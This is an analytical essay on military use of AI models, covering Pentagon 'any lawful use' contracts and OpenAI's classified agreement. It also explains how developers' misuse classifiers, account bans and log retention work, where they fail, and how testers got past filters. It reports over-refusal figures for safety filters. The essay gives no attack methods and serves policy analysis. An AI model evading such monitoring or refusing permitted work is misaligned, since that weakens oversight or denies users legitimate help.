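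Google's next steps support part of this criticism, though they don't show that it has built a weapon. In December 2025 it brought its Gemini models to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for all three million of the department's personnel. Alphabet Workers Union's *AWU Statement on Google’s Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) called the deal deeply troubling. The 2018 principles might have allowed it, since the main purpose of an office assistant is not to injure anyone. The classified deal of April 2026 is much harder to reconcile with those principles, because it allows any lawful government purpose, so Google could no longer promise to keep its AI out of weaponised systems.

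Nolan reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal, and that the number later rose to about a thousand. Google went ahead anyway. The staff may have failed partly because they no longer had a pledge to hold the company to. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had also weakened workers, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Each company that loosened its rules made it easier for the next to defend doing the same, and a Google DeepMind researcher feared that the terms would be hard to tighten later.

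### How little it takes to change a policy

None of the four companies needed anyone's consent to change its policy, and at most they gave notice. OpenAI gave none in January 2024, but it did for at least two later revisions. A copy of its policy printed on October 3, 2025, shows that OpenAI had posted the new text at least 26 days before that text took effect, and it posted the November 2026 revision 30 days ahead. Customers can use that time to object or leave, but they can't keep the old terms.

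Outsiders also depend on the company to describe its edits honestly, or on someone to compare the versions. OpenAI said in the changelog for its latest revision that it had added approval requirements for national security and law enforcement. But its January 2024 entry mentions only clarity and "more service-specific guidance", so readers would not learn from it that a military ban had existed.

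Developers can also use this power to tighten their rules, so it is a problem for armies as well as for their critics. By the end of October 2025, a defence ministry that had started using ChatGPT for logistics after the 2024 edit would have needed OpenAI's approval to continue.

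## Government contracts and the "any lawful use" term

A military can negotiate a contract that fixes the rules for using a model, so that the supplier can't rewrite them. Anthropic's early contracts with US agencies kept its public use policy and added exceptions. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has asked for simpler contracts that set aside the developer's policy and let it use the model for any lawful purpose. How much a developer gives up by agreeing depends on what the law forbids, which is less than most people would guess for autonomous weapons and purchased personal data.

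### The four agreements of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The first payments were much smaller. OpenAI had won its award a month earlier, and CDAO initially committed $1.9 million to it, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

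OpenAI's public policy still governed this work. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the requirement from the June announcement: "All use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines." The Pentagon had therefore accepted rules that OpenAI could change without asking it, and OpenAI changed them that October.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards were "other transaction agreements", a flexible type of contract that the Pentagon favours for AI. They fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing. Poulson noted in an article on OpenAI's work for US Cyber Command that this exempts them from disclosure in the government's public spending database. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the ordinary rules also require a defence contractor to keep working during a dispute, even if it believes the Pentagon has broken the contract.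 Commercial contracts seldom require this. The parties to an other transaction agreement can include a similar duty, but it doesn't apply automatically, so in a dispute over use an AI developer may be freer to stop work than a missile manufacturer.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to do more than sell access to a model. Under an information-sharing provision, the Pentagon may give them test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies in turn brief officials on what current and future models can do, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible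 AI". Engineers and policy staff from each company take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real-world scenarios. They also forecast the risks of their companies' upcoming models.

Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's 2024 edit, objected to the forecasting because it lets companies judge the dangers of their own products. The Pentagon could hardly exclude the developers, who know about unreleased models before anyone else, but that doesn't justify relying on them alone.

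The pages reveal much less about limits on use. All four contracts mention refining models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast some doubt on the limits the companies claimed to have set. The phrase "autonomous systems" could cover supply robots as well as armed ones, so it is weak evidence about weapons. OpenAI's contract of February 27, 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight" that might be more informative, but the Pentagon blacked out all of it. The xAI and Google documents have no such section, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, which could include one.

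The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract version, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would deliver models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, had requested only signed documents, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was one. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said the document was not the final version. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the words and dropped them when OpenAI objected. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract with OpenAI contained them.

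Both parties now deny that the contract contains the phrase, so it is probably not in force. A separate paper shows that they agreed to a modification numbered P00003 on February 6, but the final text may differ from a draft with the same number. The draft is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards. It could also mean fewer of the needless refusals that had frustrated the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Either way, permission for every lawful use is of little help to an officer if the model refuses the request.

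### The order of January 2026

In an AI strategy memorandum dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) interpreted this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

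Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not imposed by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the obstacles. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive rather than a statute, so the board could arguably waive parts of them.

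In June, President Trump applied the same thinking to the intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

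*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the termination order as aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The order's text doesn't go quite that far, because a company that asks for a limit during negotiations has not disabled anything. But a supplier that kept refusing certain uses would have good reason to worry.

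Civilian agencies came close to adopting a similar rule. In early 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a clause for all its AI contracts. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. It would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though the company had accepted that developer's standard online terms and could not negotiate them.

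Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that by June, GSA had pulled back from the sweeping licence in a revised draft and was inviting comments. The draft also required the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI published an extract of its agreement the next day and announced additions on March 2. OpenAI named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The published contract language is weaker than the red lines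 in several places.

The extract begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, its own operational requirements and established protocols for safety and oversight. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and probably writes most of the protocols, so these terms are unlikely to stop it from doing something it has decided to do.

The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control", a condition that the red line does not include. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not stop the model from directing it. The ban on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under those rules.

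The next sentence cites Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, and requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. That requirement would have little purpose if the contract barred OpenAI's models from such systems altogether.

For intelligence work, the contract lists the authorities that govern private information: the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches; the National Security Act of 1947; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA); Executive Order 12333, the president's standing instructions to the intelligence agencies; and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons, who are mainly citizens and permanent residents. Hardly any programme is unconstrained, since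 even a very broad one has some internal rules. A final sentence allows the system to be used for domestic law enforcement only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws.

SiliconANGLE (2026) also noted that the words "private information" did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. The March additions that OpenAI published bar intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, and record that the Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This wording is especially valuable because it appears to forbid something that the law allows.

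The clause still leaves room for argument. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" would not obviously cover an analyst who searches a purchased database for foreign suspects and also finds Americans. The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that analyzing legally purchased data complies with those laws. OpenAI would have the stronger argument on that point, since the more specific sentence would otherwise have no effect.

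OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a "new agreement". According to SiliconANGLE, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the requirement as "a follow-on modification", and modifying an existing contract sounds easier than getting a new agreement.

OpenAI relies less on this wording than on the controls it keeps. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates and can change at its "full discretion", and the Pentagon does not get versions trained without safeguards. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon violated it. OpenAI staff with security clearances also remain "in the loop", but their role sounds more like support than inspection. According to The Intercept, the contract provides for engineers who help personnel set up and use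 the system, possibly at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

Cloud deployment is also OpenAI's main reason for confidence about weapons. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working data link could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre. Such a drone would be less dependable, because jamming the link would cut it off from the model.

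OpenAI's discretion over its safety systems has been hard to reconcile with government policy since June. A filter that blocks an officer's request prevents that use of the system, and an update to the filter could count as a material modification under NSPM-11. OpenAI could ask for approval before each change, but it would then no longer have full discretion.

### What is public about the other agreements

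OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. How far the Pentagon did so is unclear, because much less of OpenAI's competitors' contracts is public. xAI reached a deal for classified use of its Grok models a few days before OpenAI reached its own, and Google's deal of April 2026 allows any lawful government purpose. Neither xAI nor Google answered The Intercept's questions about its contract.

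On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. In a letter to Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The only use term the Pentagon disclosed was that the technology would be available for "lawful operational use". The word "operational" might limit the permission to military operations, or it might add nothing.

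The eight companies' businesses differ so much that a single term is unlikely to mean the same thing for all of them. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services, and a cloud company hosting another developer's model can promise any lawful use of that model only as far as its agreement with the developer allows.

The Pentagon cited usage figures as evidence of success, saying that more than 1.3 million personnel had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Warren objected that these numbers measured only how much people used AI, and that the Pentagon had given no meaningful details of its testing or safeguards.

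### What the law allows

No US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren noted, and neither does Pentagon policy. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The directive distinguishes fully autonomous weapons from supervised ones, which an operator can watch and stop, and from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets a person has selected.

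The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this means judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. For example, a commander might check that civilians have left a valley, then release drones to destroy any armoured vehicles they find there in the next two hours. Nobody sees the individual targets before the drones attack, but the commander may still have complied with the directive if the drones passed their reviews and the attack followed the law of war.

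OpenAI's weapons clause is considerably weaker because it applies where some rule "requires human control", while the directive calls for human judgment instead. OpenAI could argue that the parties must have meant the directive's standard, since the clause would otherwise have almost no effect. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause without effect. Still, OpenAI should not have had to rely on that argument for one of its three red lines.

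Even military officers have misread the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021, a colonel who worked on defences against drones said that it required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says he was wrong.

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons and sets standards for testing. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate" has lacked a clear definition. Past decisions might show what the Pentagon considers appropriate, but DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. In *The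 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant and argued for updating the existing definitions.

A language model is more likely to help choose targets than to fly a drone, and the directive covers that use less fully. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a model ranks 200 buildings and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, a person has selected the targets and the weapon is semi-autonomous at most. A House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said would be a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would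 go further and treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right.

The policy may also change soon. NSPM-11 required an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hurried revision could put US troops at risk from their own weapons, and that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems.

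Demand for autonomous weapons is growing. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo, obtained by Vincent, that calls for the command to begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

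The law on personal data has a different gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's phone location history from a phone company. That case concerned records the company was compelled to hand over, so an agency that buys location data from a broker can argue that the ruling does not apply. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

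AI makes this gap matter more. A dataset of everyone's movements is of limited use if analysts must search it by hand, but a model could pick out everyone who attended a particular protest and summarise where they went afterwards. OpenAI was reassured by the Pentagon's view that mass domestic surveillance is illegal. That view helps only if the Pentagon counts analysing bought data as surveillance, so the March addition was useful.

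### Whether citing a law adds anything

A contract for "all lawful purposes" already excludes unlawful ones. If the Pentagon used a model in breach of FISA, it would exceed the contract's permission even if the contract did not mention FISA. Listing statutes makes these limits clearer but does not prohibit anything more. Citing a law can add limits when the parties also record how they interpret it, as they did for purchased data, or when they fix the version that applies.

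OpenAI's FAQ says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extract only partly supports this. It specifies a version only for Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023. The years 1947 and 1978 also appear, but only in the names of statutes that Congress has amended many times since. The phrase "applicable law" most naturally means whatever law applies at the time.

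The 2023 date appears only in the sentence about testing, and the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon relaxed its directive, OpenAI could argue convincingly that testing must still meet the 2023 standard, but it would have a weaker case that the earlier rules on human control still applied. Unpublished parts of the contract may contain a general sentence saying that later changes to the cited laws don't affect the contract. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the full text.

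Only Congress can amend a statute, and the public can usually watch it do so. The president can rewrite an executive order alone, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, although it must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change. A contract that follows current Pentagon policy therefore lets the Pentagon, as the customer, loosen the restrictions on itself.

Hegseth's January memorandum ordered the Pentagon to use models free of constraints on lawful applications, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI won firm limits in the agreement signed seven weeks later. Clauses that only restate the law would comply with the order but add no protection, while any that go beyond the law would conflict with it. The ban on monitoring Americans with bought data does seem to go beyond the law, so the Pentagon either made a real concession there or reads the ban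 more narrowly than OpenAI does.

### Who should set the limits

The government bases its case on accountability. Trump's memorandum attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" from elections down to the people who carry out a mission. Under it, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties when their organisations use AI. Traditional rules of engagement also constrain the military's use of AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

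There is also a practical argument for the "any lawful use" term. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon could face eight definitions of "targeting", and an officer who switched models mid-operation would have to know which one applied. Even some critics of military AI accept part of this argument. Khlaaf, who wants stronger safeguards, told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private corporations make determinations in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

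This case is convincing where elected representatives have made a decision, but they mostly haven't made one about AI models. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. Where the only rule is a Pentagon directive, the organisation that wants to use the weapon also writes the rule, and a developer who insists on a limit is not overruling Congress. The civil liberties group EPIC doubted that the government would restrain itself, and in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) it accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

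*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, called the Pentagon's "all lawful use" term "highly unusual language". Developers' limits are a poor substitute for legislation because they work only while every serious supplier insists on them. Once several companies had accepted lawful use, the Pentagon could take its work to them.

A US Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. The gap in the rules on purchased data might therefore remain even if the bill passed.

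Legislators also need to know what the existing contracts permit. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight May agreements. She asked whether their terms were identical, whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic, and how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate". She also asked about the use of AI on bulk data about Americans, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She set a deadline of July 20. By her account, an earlier request in March had produced no details of the contracts.

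Asking the companies instead has since become harder. Crowell & Moring reported that on November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

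## How developers detect and punish breaches on their own services

Developers are most likely to catch a breach on their own services, where they can see the traffic. Suppose someone registers with a chatbot as the head of a laboratory that doesn't exist and asks for help producing more of a banned toxin. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit such requests, and their safeguards handle this kind best.

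### From sign-up to ban

The check at sign-up is probably the weakest. Anthropic lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among its reasons for banning people, so it evidently checks where sign-ups come from. But people can disguise their location and invent a name. In its June 2025 misuse report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described banning accounts whose users seemed to be applying for remote IT jobs under false pretences. The behaviour matched schemes that others had linked to North Korea, but OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities.

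Registration leaves a record that can later help link an account to hackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned accounts, at least one of which had an email address that hackers had reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

Once the man has access, his request reaches a model whose developer has trained it to refuse such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, without any filters, responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious biological requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Rewording the request also works less well than it did. On a fixed set of prompts written to trick earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 10% of the severe biological ones and Astra refused 98%, though the comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI aimed the prompts at its older models. After a refusal,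 the man can still try again in different words.

OpenAI separately checks conversations with two classifiers in sequence. A fast one flags conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking. For flagged conversations, a slower one assigns the answer to one of OpenAI's threat categories and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the answering model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful text is coming, the system withholds the text until another check finishes.

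Anthropic's most capable public models pass flagged questions to another model instead of refusing them. When a classifier flags an exchange with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a less capable Claude model answers and the user is notified. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic limits the computation such checks require. In one version tested, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier did little harm because it led only to a closer check. The larger classifier read each answer together with its question, since an answer can look harmless by itself.

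These systems cover only a few subjects. OpenAI's two-stage system looks for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Fable 5's classifiers cover the same fields, plus attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Neither covers targeting software or searches of location databases. Anthropic might still notice these uses, because its Safeguards Team monitors for breaches of the whole policy. But the error rates the companies have published for their classifiers mostly concern biology, chemistry and hacking.

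Repeated flags count against a user's account. At OpenAI, an account that passes a set threshold may get a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", a manual one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, switch it to a stricter setting, suggest that the user apply for a vetted access programme, remove access to advanced biology, or suspend or ban the account.

Anthropic warns API customers based on the amount of forbidden activity across their whole account, so a single offender among a company's thousands of users might not trigger a warning. OpenAI gives such companies the option of attaching an identifier to each user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the others.

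Users whom Anthropic bans can appeal through a form and can still log in to delete their accounts. Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

As a last step, a developer can report a user to the authorities. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) counts only reports about child sexual abuse, which go to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. There were 15,079 in the first half of 2026, and in 84% of them software had matched an upload to a file already known to be illegal. No comparable check exists for weapons, because there is no known original to match a question about a toxin against.

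Authorities can also demand data from the company. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two government demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and handed over data in response to both. It also received 20 demands for other data and handed over data in response to seven. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of accounts it bans.

### What customers with reduced retention escape

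The later steps depend on records of conversations, which many business customers don't want their AI supplier to keep. Under a "zero data retention" arrangement, the developer does not store prompts and answers after processing them. A classifier can still block an answer because it runs during the conversation, but the developer's staff can't review past conversations or notice that a series of requests that each look harmless adds up to a weapons project.

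Anthropic closed this gap for its strongest models. From June 2026, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar ability, for businesses as well as individuals. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. The rule also applied on other companies' clouds, and Anthropic tells customers that these policies "follow the model". In 2024, by contrast, customers on Google's cloud could expect Anthropic to see only how much they used Claude.

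In August, OpenAI was testing an alternative to Anthropic's data-log requirement, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that eligible customers could use its newest model with zero retention until a replacement for the requirement, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was ready.

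Under the new system, the records are kept in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer does any human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes customer-owned storage and fully automated review as options each customer can choose. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse.

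Customers can plausibly be relied on to review their own use when the offender is a rogue employee, because a bank's security staff, for example, would want to catch one. This is less reassuring if management ordered the forbidden work. If a drone manufacturer decided to write targeting software with Claude, it would be reviewing its own breach, and Anthropic would have to rely on whatever its automated checks picked up.

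Klyman's study of use policies notes that enforcing them often requires developers to monitor their users closely, which can lead to privacy breaches if the developer protects the data badly. Reading all users' messages could also seem inconsistent with a policy that bans surveillance.

### Ban counts and misuse reports

Anthropic reported in February 2025 that it had banned 1.1 million accounts in half a year. The count fell to 690,000 in its August 2025 update, rose to 1.45 million in its January 2026 update, and then jumped to 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The last figure is about 63,000 bans a day, so software must have made nearly all of the decisions.

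Anthropic doesn't explain the jump or break the total down by rule. The total can include people who broke the use policy, signed up from the wrong country or broke the terms of service in some other way. Mass-produced fake accounts probably caused much of the jump. Anthropic has described competitors using thousands of them at a time to copy its models. Readers can't tell from the total how many of the 11.4 million cases involved weapons.

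Users appealed Anthropic's bans 398,000 times in the first half of 2026 and won about 42,000 times, or roughly one time in ten, up from about one in 24 in late 2024. The recent rate can't be applied to all bans, because someone running a thousand fake accounts is unlikely to appeal. But by reversing those 42,000 bans, Anthropic admitted that it had wrongly locked out many people, and others who were wrongly banned presumably didn't appeal.

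OpenAI has publicly described individual cases since 2024. The news site Parameter reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. Some of these cases involve states and conduct close to what the surveillance clause covers. That October, OpenAI banned users linked to China who had sought help designing tools to monitor social media for government clients. In February 2026 it banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote criticism of the United States. Its operators also used ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed some of their security precautions.

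Outsiders can check parts of these reports. Two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, were already tracking hackers whose activity overlapped with that of the phishing accounts OpenAI banned in October 2025, and the 2026 influence operation's posts on X were public. So there is good reason to believe these groups existed. But only OpenAI has the conversations, so outsiders have to take its word for what ChatGPT contributed, who was behind the accounts, and whether it missed similar groups.

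Developers also can't tell how much a ban achieved. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that a banned operation, probably Russian, had come back and was writing video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) made the same point about a Chinese operator who used more than one model. When OpenAI reports that it disrupted a network, it is safest to assume only that it closed the accounts it had found. Someone with a false identity or resold access can open another account, and the developer may then see only the reseller's name.

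None of these cases is about building a weapon. Such cases may be rare, or the companies may prefer not to describe them. OpenAI, for example, already keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios confidential for fear of helping attackers.

### How often the weapons classifiers are wrong

A classifier can miss a forbidden request or flag a harmless one, and a company can easily reduce either error by accepting more of the other. Judging a classifier therefore requires both error rates, but companies don't always publish both.

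Anthropic's figures are most informative about false alarms. Its first classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this to 0.05% in a trial of a new system that scored real traffic without blocking anything. Both figures are shares of all traffic and include any real attempts at misuse, but such attempts are so rare that nearly all the flags were probably false.

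Error rates on some kinds of questions can be far above the average. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from a general exam and 26% of those from an expert-level one. A working chemist might have had harmless questions flagged several times a day by a filter that most customers would never have noticed. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so part of the problem was the classifier's limited knowledge of chemistry.

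OpenAI has published more about what its monitoring misses. According to the system card for the GPT-5.6 models, their monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological examples in a deliberately difficult test and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. These rates are hard to judge because the card gives no false-alarm rate alongside them, and a filter that blocked every conversation would score 100%.

In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra was therefore safer, but it also refused nearly five times as many harmless requests. The 17% of requests that SecureBio thought Astra should have refused but it didn't did not necessarily all produce dangerous answers, because SecureBio's standard for refusal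 may be stricter than OpenAI's, and some of the answers may have been of little use to an attacker.

Some outside biology tests do not test the filters. For the capability tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off its biological filters so that the testers could measure the model's knowledge.

All of these rates also assume that the user isn't trying very hard to get past the filter. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try, for more than 1,700 hours in total, and nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions from the final system. Experts outside the paid programme had broken an earlier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters did worse. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the UK's AI Security Institute found general methods of getting past them, often within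 hours. The testers had inside information that ordinary attackers lack, and OpenAI worked to fix what they reported, but the institute expected to find more such methods.

### Ten real cases in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations, and in 10 of them someone is seeking help with a chemical weapon. The classifier catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

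| Invented example | Real cases | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | almost none | about 9.99 million |

The company now has about 10,010 flags, and roughly one in a thousand is a real breach. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag will need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to find ten people.

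Most companies could accept blocking every flagged answer, since this disrupts only one conversation in a thousand. But banning 10,000 customers to catch ten would be absurd, so companies have good reason to block answers at once and punish customers only after further checks.

A second classifier that keeps 99% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms would leave the reviewer about 110 conversations, which take little more than a day to read. In practice it would probably do worse, because the conversations that the first classifier wrongly flagged are hard to classify, such as a toxicologist's questions about the toxin itself, and the second is likely to flag them too.

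Repeated flags also help identify misuse. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need help repeatedly, at many stages, and would therefore keep running into refusals and blocks. Someone the classifier flags by accident probably won't be flagged again soon. Toxicologists are again the exception, because they ask about toxins every working day and can easily look like persistent offenders.

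### Why "military use" is harder to detect

Chemical and biological weapons are still a fairly good subject for this method, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for the most dangerous details, so the wording of a request is strong evidence of misuse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that anyone can download. It puts chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a class with a "narrow harmless boundary", and other weapons in a class with more legitimate uses near the boundary. Some subjects, such as hate speech, depend so much on context that false alarms are a serious risk.

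A rule against military use would belong with the last group, or beyond it. Suppose someone asks Claude for the quickest way to get fuel to four depots when one bridge is closed. A supermarket chain and a tank brigade could send identical text. A classifier that reads only the conversation, however large the classifier is, cannot tell them apart because the text doesn't show who the customer is.

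In the invented example, if 1% of the 10 million conversations are about routes, drones, video tracking and similar subjects, an army could plausibly have written any of those 100,000 conversations. The company can flag them all and overwhelm its reviewers, or let them through.

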